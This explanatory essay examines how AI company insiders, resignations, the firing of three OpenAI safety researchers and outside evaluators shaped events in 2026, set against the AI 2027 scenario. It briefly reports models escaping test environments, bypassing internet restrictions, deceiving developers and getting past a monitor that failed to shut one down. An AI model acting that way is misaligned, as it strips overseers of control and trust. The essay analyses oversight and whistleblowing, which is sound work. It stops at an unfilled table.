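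Robinson cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a model in training got round restrictions on its internet access. According to the summary of his account in Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, as it should have. OpenAI had already reported both incidents. Robinson also said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on aircraft or nuclear safety. He wanted AI companies to hire such people and build in several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

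An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to, and that it was improving its security and monitoring. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* also reports that Robinson had hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak was his own. Joshua Achiam, a former OpenAI colleague, called Robinson's central criticism substantial and correct.

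An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" defended iterative deployment as a massive success. He argued that if it was now too dangerous to go much further, the company would have learned that by releasing systems. Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's work on readiness for advanced AI, objected to releasing products with known flaws, since that speeds up sales without teaching anyone much. Roon's defence works for minor mistakes, but Robinson's point was that the company and everyone else might not survive a severe one to learn from it.

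According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast. Unlike Sharma's letter, his essay gave engineers something practical they could act on right away.

### What the companies and the government did

The outcomes in the second half of 2026 were mixed. Some came with public explanations, none of which mentioned a resignation or an open letter.

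| Date in 2026 | What happened | Reason or terms reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some evaluations | To add monitoring and safeguards after models broke out | PBS |
| By early September | OpenAI pauses parts of its frontier model development | The Hugging Face attack | Axios |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | A "generational leap" towards artificial general intelligence | Axios |
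| 28 September | OpenAI cancels the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests and more deception | Voice of Sikkim |
| 29 September | OpenAI releases a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol | None reported | Voice of Sikkim |
| Late September | Six technology companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary steps that largely let them police themselves | KSAT |

OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models while it strengthened safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

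These explanations don't prove that the insiders had no influence, because a company has good reasons not to say that a former employee embarrassed it into acting. Public pressure may have made it easier for OpenAI to cancel a valuable product. But the cancellation can be explained without Coxon, since OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reportedly said that the model had shown higher levels of deception. The clearest halt of the year therefore followed from the company's tests of its own model, and the staff who ran them did not have to resign or talk to a reporter.

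OpenAI released another model the next day. It could do both because a decision about one model does not slow the race, and the executives who had agreed that the race was too fast had not agreed on how to slow it. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, Axios reported.

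President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on the day Coxon resigned that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for training, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction" but also said that if experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". The White House did set up a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do.

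Anthropic made a more concrete change in October by giving six METR researchers the same access as its employees, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. One security consultant said six people could not audit such a company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Still, the researchers could see material that Coxon and Robinson could not publish, and could talk about risk without giving up their jobs.

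### Named people and public facts

In *AI 2027*, a fictional anonymous leaker hands over a secret document in a single act. Real insiders in 2026 spoke out over about eight months, gave their names and mostly offered judgements. The public could ask what they had worked on and what they stood to gain, and could see whether their colleagues agreed, but had much less chance to check the evidence behind their judgements.

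The companies also published findings that could have served as the leak in a fictional scenario. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model had tried to escape an isolated environment in 1.5 per cent of test runs. Robinson and Coxon were telling people how seriously to take facts that were already at least partly public, a task that requires an insider's reputation more than internal documents.

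OpenBrain's fictional chief executive pretends to be neutral and steers the committee towards carrying on. Amodei and Altman said publicly that the pace was too fast, but their companies kept building. Insiders have little to expose when an executive already admits the danger. Confidential files became an issue again around the time of Robinson's essay, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and accused them of mishandling sensitive company information.

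## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang after investigating a leak that all three deny making. They worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions, and two of them had helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, but the researchers say the company used those rules as a pretext for removing people who spoke up about safety or worked closely with outsiders. Neither side has published evidence that settles the question.

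### From a proposal to a leak inquiry

The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times also published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Many current models write out their reasoning in words that people can check for signs of misbehaviour, and the three researchers feared that new designs would hide more of that reasoning. In the summer of 2026, Redwood Research's chief scientist at the time, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote a proposal asking AI companies not to use designs of this kind. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

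In August Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

By then Greenblatt was also working as a contractor for METR, helping it read the records of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had made Korbak its main technical contact for that investigation. Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. So two of the three researchers had work reasons to be in touch with Greenblatt, who was also campaigning about model design.

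On 1 September the technology news site The Information published an article about the design of OpenAI's new model, Astra. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told its staff that it was investigating a leak.

The company's security team called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to read their Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. A guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out. The Journal broke the news on Thursday 1 October.

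### Two accounts of the dismissals

OpenAI first said that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 9 October it gave a longer answer, printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In it, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. They said that the company forgives good-faith mistakes, encourages critical debate and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They would not give details, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and they thought a public exchange would be unproductive.

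OpenAI also said in a statement to NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The researchers had published their account on 8 October, in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and in posts on X. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being the source for The Information's article. They wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". According to Associated Press (2026), Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models open to monitoring, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three say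 OpenAI never told them in writing what information they were accused of mishandling.

The reasons they say they heard differed from person to person.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
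| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, and using disappearing messages | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once |

OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself, so it is unclear what it objected to in her case. Wang says she told nobody what the email contained.

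### What nobody has shown

There is no public proof that any of the three researchers gave company secrets to Greenblatt or to a reporter. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to The Information. OpenAI has publicly accused the researchers of mishandling information, a charge that is broader than being the article's source and easier to establish. For example, an employee could break a rule about messaging apps without revealing any secret.

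The researchers haven't proved their claim about the motive either. While still employed at OpenAI, Korbak wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes this along with a post in which Balesni, naming OpenAI as his employer, put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent. The company evidently tolerated some blunt public criticism from them, but it may have objected much more to private contact with outsiders.

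Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that three different reasons delivered at the same moment look like a pretext. I think this is only suggestive, because an investigation that starts with one leak and searches several people's phones and accounts may well find a different violation for each. Holding the meetings at the same time would also stop the employees from warning one another. Comparing the researchers with the other people security questioned would be more telling. If some of those people had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, the researchers' case would be much stronger.

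The disappearing messages make it harder for OpenAI to show that the researchers revealed secrets and for the researchers to show that they didn't.

Contact with outsiders is also weak evidence of a leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 employees know a model's design and one of them has talked to a reporter. The source has a 60 per cent chance of having private chats with outside safety researchers, and each of the others has a 10 per cent chance. Finding such chats on an employee's phone would raise the chance that she is the source from 1 per cent to only about 6 per cent, because about ten innocent colleagues would have similar chats.

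OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping quiet in public, since a full explanation could expose the secrets it was trying to protect. That risk doesn't explain why it would give the researchers nothing in writing. Balesni invited the company to write to them directly with any specific concern. A lawyer expecting a lawsuit might well advise against replying, but the three can't answer the most serious part of the accusation without those details.

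### The dismissals of April 2024

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances. She gave no names in that post, but an obvious precedent is the company's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, after an internal investigation. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, which relies on a report by The Information, said it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked.

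Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, and Izmailov had worked there before moving to reasoning research. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* described the dismissals as following an internal power struggle, because Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Sam Altman the previous November. Aschenbrenner also appears not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. That makes retaliation conceivable, but several others who seem not to have signed left voluntarily.

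Aschenbrenner gave his side in June 2024. Mowshowitz relayed it in *OpenAI #8* with the caveat "at least according to Leopold". Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a planning document on safety and security, which he had checked for sensitive information and then shared with three outside researchers for comment. He also said OpenAI had reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about its poor security. OpenAI later said the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal.

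His account closely resembles Balesni's. Both men say they removed the secrets from a document before showing it to outside experts. One explanation is that OpenAI uses leak rules against safety staff it finds troublesome. Another is that safety researchers ask outsiders for comments more often than other engineers do, and so break strict confidentiality rules more often. Both could be true. Two episodes in two and a half years are too few to tell, and the public knows almost nothing about Izmailov's case.

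### What evaluators need and companies guard

A model's design is one of a company's most valuable secrets because a rival could copy it, but it also affects how far people can supervise the model, so anyone checking the company's safety claims has reason to ask about it. This conflict contributed to the dispute and would exist even if everyone at OpenAI had behaved impeccably. Korbak's job was to help outsiders understand what OpenAI's agents had done, while Glaese was trying to keep those outsiders from learning anything a competitor could use.

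Companies particularly worry that evaluators working on their premises could carry secrets to rivals. The worry has some basis, because the field is small and people change jobs often. METR itself has hired Greenblatt since the investigation.

Anthropic admitted six METR employees on 15 October and gave them office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic told its staff to share information with the evaluators except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. Model architectures were also the subject on which Balesni had been trying to get companies to agree.

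*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see the unpublished evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

The first big test came three weeks later, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say which of them depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but have to trust METR about what it contains.

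Before the dismissals, OpenAI had tried a narrower pilot review of its AI monitoring system. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each researcher had an escort on site and used a device that could not leave the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators were not allowed to disclose what it had removed.

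Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for on-site security, talks with employees, publication and cooling-off periods. The cooling-off periods presumably limit how soon an assessor can join a rival.

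The assessors will have considerable access, including to unreleased models and some training data, but OpenAI must approve in advance which employees Apollo's team may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

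Other critics focused on how much the company decides for itself. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and can withhold information on several grounds. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Korbak, who also has a dispute with the company, reached a similar view and called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and the planned investigations but agreed that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

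### Whether evaluators can replace leaks

Unlike a leaker, a good evaluator can ask follow-up questions, compare documents and run her own tests, and nobody can dismiss her findings as the work of one disgruntled employee. She also doesn't have to break a contract. If METR had been on site in *AI 2027*, the worried researchers could have asked it to check their evidence, and the public might have had a professional opinion instead of a leaked memo.

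But evaluators can easily miss something that an employee could have pointed out. Under Apollo's terms, an employee outside the approved group cannot tell the team in confidence where to look, because OpenAI would learn of the approach before the employee could say much. Someone who fears for her job would be unwise to try. And Apollo can publish what an approved employee says only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

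Apollo did win one useful concession, which lets it say when OpenAI refuses to attest to something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A reader would then know that Apollo had heard something it could not report. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would have helped both him and OpenAI by settling in advance whether he could use Signal.

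### A purge without a security state

In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain carries out its purge before any leak and while under a defence contract. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after a leak, and it did not need security clearances or a government order to do so. Its confidentiality policies, its own investigators and an American employer's ordinary power to dismiss people were enough. *AI 2027* is right that safety staff can lose their jobs over suspected disloyalty, but it probably overestimates how much government involvement a company needs to dismiss them.

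OpenBrain fires people for what they might do. OpenAI's dismissals were on a much smaller scale, and the company denies that it was removing sympathisers.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang were arguing their case in public about a week after losing their jobs, unlike the people OpenBrain fires. OpenAI's standard exit papers no longer barred criticism, as they had for people who left in early 2024.

The researchers disclosed nothing about Astra. Their letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise on outside assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and protect open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. The public learned very little about any danger that might lie behind the workplace dispute, though it learned a lot about the dispute itself. A scenario writer could plausibly have OpenBrain's former employees give interviews in June without revealing any secrets.

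### Frightened colleagues and angry politicians

The dismissals may have deterred other employees, but the evidence comes mostly from the dismissed researchers, who have the strongest reason to think so. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues said they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The three researchers made the same point in their letter. OpenAI's research leaders replied that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety groups.

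Mowshowitz noticed that most outsiders who discussed the case sided with the researchers, but people at OpenAI did not comment. Fear would explain their silence, but so would ignorance of the facts, instructions from lawyers, or a belief that the company was right. Before October, Korbak and Balesni had shown that an OpenAI employee could criticise the company by name. A large drop in their colleagues' posting since the summer would be better evidence that employees have become afraid to speak than silence about one disputed case, about which most of them know no more than newspapers have reported.

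Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to send the company a demand for transparency, Common Dreams reported. The head of Guardrails Alliance, a political action committee, accused OpenAI of punishing the people it had hired to keep the public safe. Neither had seen the evidence. Casar had already proposed a pause in advanced AI development in September, and the dismissals gave him a new example to support it.

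California sued OpenAI in November, though not over the dismissals. The state's attorney general accused the company of an "internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the suit concerns around 80 incidents involving OpenAI's AI, including the Hugging Face attack.

The publicity does not appear to have changed any decision. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* noted its public agreement that models should remain open to monitoring, but the company did not reinstate anyone. It signed up its assessors six weeks later, but Altman had promised them before the dismissals, and OpenAI had also accepted outside assessment under the White House accord. The case probably made reporters examine the terms more closely.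 NPR, for instance, mentioned the dismissals when it reported on the new programme and quoted Korbak on the programme's shortcomings.

Every public story about the dismissals also reached OpenAI's staff, so publicity and deterrence don't simply offset each other. An employee who reads that three respected researchers lost their jobs over their dealings with outsiders may become angrier with her employer and also more careful herself. Wiblin argues that companies respond to outside pressure partly because they fear losing staff. This pressure works through staff only if employees show their anger by objecting or leaving.

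If the three are telling the truth, the investigation may also lead cautious colleagues to conclude that leaking anonymously is safer than consulting an outside expert with permission. Korbak and Balesni were easy to investigate because talking to outsiders was part of their work. An employee who had no such contacts and spoke once to a reporter would have left much less for security to find.

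## Do scenario writers give insiders too much power or too little?

Too few insiders at AI companies have spoken out for anyone to know how often warnings work. Scenario writers can start from the longer record in other industries, but it isn't a close match for a researcher worried about a new model, because much of it concerns fraud, which is illegal and has usually already happened.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

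In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; final version in The Journal of Finance, 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, removed the small, dismissed and apparently frivolous ones, and kept 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. Nearly all the companies settled without admitting anything, so these are alleged frauds. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the alleged fraud.

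Managers or directors revealed the fraud themselves in 64 of the cases. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152, or 17 per cent, which was more than short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls), journalists, auditors or any other group. The Securities and Exchange Commission exposed only 7 per cent. Scenario writers who need a secret to come out tend to choose an employee, but somebody else exposed about five in six of these 152 cases.

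Employees may matter more in AI than these figures suggest. Short sellers can't easily bet against a private company, and few outsiders have had a legal duty to inspect a frontier model. Dyck and colleagues also acknowledge that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists, in which case 17 per cent is too low.

The most famous whistleblower is not always the person who started the public reaction. The press called Sherron Watkins the Enron whistleblower, but the researchers credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, because the scandal was already coming out when she became known. Jacob Coxon may be a similar case, as the best-known figure in a reaction that the attack on Hugging Face had probably started.

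Of the employees who gave their names, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. This figure relies on their own accounts, and it includes a HealthSouth vice president who was himself sentenced to 27 months in prison. More than a third of the whistleblowers stayed anonymous. Those who spoke up presumably decided it was worth the consequences, so those who kept quiet may have expected worse.

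Money seems to have made a large difference. Under a federal law, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers, and such cases are common in healthcare. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds and 14 per cent of the others. The researchers looked for signs that the rewards had also attracted more frivolous lawsuits and found none.

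Legal protection without a reward had no visible effect on whistleblowing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave corporate whistleblowers new protection against dismissal, and the share of frauds exposed by employees then fell from 18 to 13 per cent. The later period has only 38 cases, so the fall amounts to about two people, but the share did not rise. California's protection for AI whistleblowers may disappoint its supporters in the same way. New York City's proposal to pay them a share of fines looks more promising on this evidence, though someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule would get nothing.

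### Three famous warnings

On 27 January 1986, the day before the space shuttle Challenger was due to launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, heard that the night would be very cold. They feared the rubber seals in the rockets' joints would stiffen and let hot gas through. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed what happened next from testimony.

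That evening, on a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest temperature at which the seals had flown. The forecast for launch time was about 26 degrees. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, which gave Thiokol a veto at that point.

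Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then withdrew its objection, and the shuttle broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

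Lund testified that the company normally had to show that its rocket was ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove that it would fail, which he couldn't do. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that most of the seals held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. The safety team in the fictional *AI 2027* faces the same demand for proof, which is one of the scenario's more convincing details.

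The warning also stopped with Stanley Reinartz, a NASA project manager, who confirmed that he had decided not to pass it to the officials above him. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. In *AI 2027*, the company's leaders hear the researchers out in person, so the researchers are treated better than Boisjoly was.

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave documents to the press, and newspapers began publishing them in June 2013. Some of them showed that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. President Obama ordered some limits after seven months, and Congress ended the bulk collection after two years. Section 702, another legal power that the documents had made controversial, lasted much longer. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US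 Tech Policy Roundup*, it lapsed in June 2026 because Congress couldn't agree on renewing it, and the agencies still expected to continue under existing approvals until March 2027.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, released internal research in 2021, including findings about Instagram and teenagers' mental health. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act the following year. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reported that the bill was still dividing the parties at the end of 2025. In May 2026, Facebook's owner, Meta, and three other companies settled a school district's lawsuit over social media addiction, the first such case set for trial. Haugen's documents may have encouraged such lawsuits, but nobody can say by how much.

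Both leakers had authentic documents, worldwide attention and many sympathetic legislators. One leak led to a fairly narrow law after two years, but the law the other leaker wanted still hadn't passed after four. In *AI 2027* the leak, the new oversight committee and the vote all happen within about a month.

### Fiction and record at each step

The table compares the two at each of the five steps from a worry to a decision.

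| Step | In the scenarios (fiction) | In real cases | Power that writers give insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider knows | Only insiders have seen the evidence about a secret model | Companies and a victim disclosed the main incidents of 2026 | Too much for now, perhaps not later |
| Is willing to speak | One anonymous leaker; dismissed staff stay silent | Former staff speak under their own names, while current staff are more careful | Too little for former staff |
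| Reaches an audience | Leaders hear the warning, then a newspaper prints it | Reporters are easy to reach, but managers can block a warning inside | Too much inside the company |
| Is believed | A memo about ambiguous tests causes uproar | People believe contracts readily, and technical warnings mainly when colleagues confirm them | Too much for a single memo |
| Someone acts | A committee votes within weeks | Companies quickly concede things that cost them little; new laws take years | Too much for a leaker, too little for staff acting together |

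A single document does sometimes get a company to change course. OpenAI changed its exit agreements within days of the first article about them. Wiblin recounts that a draft federal bill leaked late in 2026, after Anthropic had been circulating it privately. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could have asked a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, and an order would have expired after 45 days. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrode state laws, though it did not offer to let states halt training themselves. Any lawyer could read the draft or the exit agreements and see what was wrong with them. Scenario writers give insiders too much power when they expect the same response to a technical memo that experts disagree about.

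Readers who already have a view are especially hard to persuade. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that people who feared AI would find the 2024 Right to Warn letter reassuring evidence that insiders shared their fears, while sceptics would see it as more proof that the worriers had no evidence. The New York Times article published with the letter contained one specific complaint, that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, and Microsoft denied it at the time.

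Scenarios can also overestimate how much new information a leak would give the public. By autumn 2026, AI companies had already disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and deceived their developers. A real memo like the one about Agent-4 might have been front-page news for only a day. But a leak may reveal more if one company gets far ahead and stops releasing its best models, as in *AI 2027*.

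Governments sometimes act quickly on AI, but no AI insider's warning is known to have made one act as quickly as the government does in *AI 2027*. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, and it lifted the controls by the end of the month. This makes the White House's quick contract amendment in *AI 2027* believable. Legislators can also introduce bills quickly. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models on the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, and that two representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days later. Passing a bill takes much longer. None of the 11 bills in a separate AI package had reached the House floor by mid-September. Saxena reported that Jay Obernolte, one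 of the sponsors, called the process "frustratingly slow" at an industry conference.

Scenario writers tend to underrate former employees. The staff whom the fictional OpenBrain fires stay silent, unlike the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. People who leave can also change an industry by building something else. Brookings gives the example of the eight engineers who left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 to found Fairchild Semiconductor, which helped lay the foundations of modern computing.

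The effect of repeated small disclosures is harder to judge. Each of the warnings from 2024 to 2026 may have made the next one easier to believe, which a plot with a single dramatic leak can't show. But repetition can also dull people's reactions. In July 1985, NASA formally restricted shuttle launches because of the seals, but a project manager waived the restriction for six flights in a row before Challenger. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that managers had come to treat the fault as an acceptable risk. In *AI 2027*, the public similarly stops listening after earlier scares come to nothing.

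Leak inquiries hardly appear in the scenarios, although companies prepare for them. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* mentions that OpenAI was advertising for an "insider risk investigator" by January 2024. Companies also have to guard against spies. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, police arrested a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms weeks before the company dismissed the three researchers.

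*AI 2027* describes a purge and wiretaps before the leak but no hunt for the leaker afterwards. An inquiry could easily change the plot. The ten alignment researchers would be obvious suspects during the weeks when they had to brief the committee, and OpenBrain could suspend them during the investigation. The four committee members who vote to slow down in the race ending might then never hear from them.

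*AI 2027* deserves more credit than most other scenarios for how it portrays employees who side with management, because it includes both sceptical researchers and a staff protest in support of the chief executive. Most other scenarios divide the workforce into a worried minority and a silent majority. At OpenAI in 2023, the majority openly backed the chief executive. In *Platformer*'s view, most employees preferred to work at a conventional start-up.

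### Reasons to give insiders more power

Wiblin thinks companies give way to outside pressure partly because they fear losing staff and partly because many people inside them want to do the right thing. Public criticism can support those people in internal arguments. He thinks employees, journalists and informed critics have achieved a remarkable amount given how little effort has gone into holding the companies to account. He expects such pressure to matter more as AI speeds up, because legislators won't have time to act.

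The argument about losing staff is sound, as OpenAI's experience in 2023 showed. The claim about value for money is harder to test. Nobody has counted the campaigns that failed, and the best-known successes, such as those over exit agreements and the wording of a draft bill, required the companies to give up little. Pressure that reliably wins small concessions is still worth having, but that doesn't show it would make a company shelve its best model.

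Insiders also influence companies through their ordinary work, but scenario writers almost always leave this out. Brookings points out that even fairly new employees can affect which features a company builds first, how it tests a model and whom it hires. If a few researchers persuaded OpenBrain in 2026 to keep its models' reasoning readable, Agent-4's scheming might be obvious by the summer of 2027, and there would be no ambiguous evidence, leak or close vote. This kind of influence is hard to include in a scenario because it can prevent the crisis that the plot depends on.

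The three researchers OpenAI dismissed were working on almost exactly this problem. If companies do keep their models' reasoning readable, the proposals and meetings of 2026 may have mattered more than any resignation letter.

### Reasons to give them less

*How useful is the information you get*, by Buck and Anders, estimates how much more employees know than outsiders. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, asks how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to him as a job at a frontier AI company. The ball would show him only what he would eventually learn as an outsider. His median guess is 2.5 months, and he says that company staff he asked gave similar answers.

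Buck is unusually well connected, so an ordinary reader or a legislator would be much further behind. But his reasons apply more widely. Companies now release most models soon after training them, an employee sees only her own company's secrets, and much of what researchers know about misalignment doesn't depend on the technical details that companies hide. Insiders know much more, though, about how a company trains its models to behave and which of its leaders would make good decisions under pressure. Some employees told him that this information had moderately changed their views on the risk of misalignment, while others said it hadn't made much difference.

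Outsiders can be only 2.5 months behind on average and still miss a few very large secrets. OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, to itself for about ten months. A whistleblower needs only one important fact, and a document can convince people of something they had heard only as a rumour. Buck and Anders also expect employees' advantage to grow if AI starts to speed up AI research, because the leading company could then keep its best models private. In *AI 2027*, the AI eventually makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that rate, an outsider who is 2.5 months behind has missed about eleven years of progress. The estimate is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt insiders' advantage in a story set in 2026 than in the final months of *AI 2027*.

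Employees are also replaceable, and so are the companies they work for. Google's staff failed to stop its classified military work in 2026, but even if they had succeeded, the Pentagon would have had other suppliers. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) lists seven other companies that reached agreements with it. Similarly, an employee who stops her own company from building a dangerous model may not prevent such a model from being built if a rival is two months behind.

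Finally, insiders rarely hold a veto. Thiokol's engineers came closer to having one than any AI employee is known to have, because NASA had said it would not launch without their company's approval. But their managers controlled that approval and overruled them within half an hour.

The evidence suggests that scenario writers give too much power to one person with a secret memo and too little to large groups of employees, who may want to go faster.

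### A calculation with invented numbers

A rough calculation puts the five steps together. Suppose that a company has built a dangerous model. The chance that an insider knows is 0.8. If she knows, the chance that she is willing to speak is 0.5. If she is willing, she reaches an audience with a chance of 0.9, the audience believes her with a chance of 0.6, and someone with power then acts with a chance of 0.3. All five numbers are invented. The chance that the warning changes the decision is

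0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.065, or about 6 per cent.

The table follows 100 such dangers through the steps. For each step, the last column gives the overall chance of success if that step were certain and the others stayed the same.

| Step | Chance | Warnings left out of 100 | Overall chance if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
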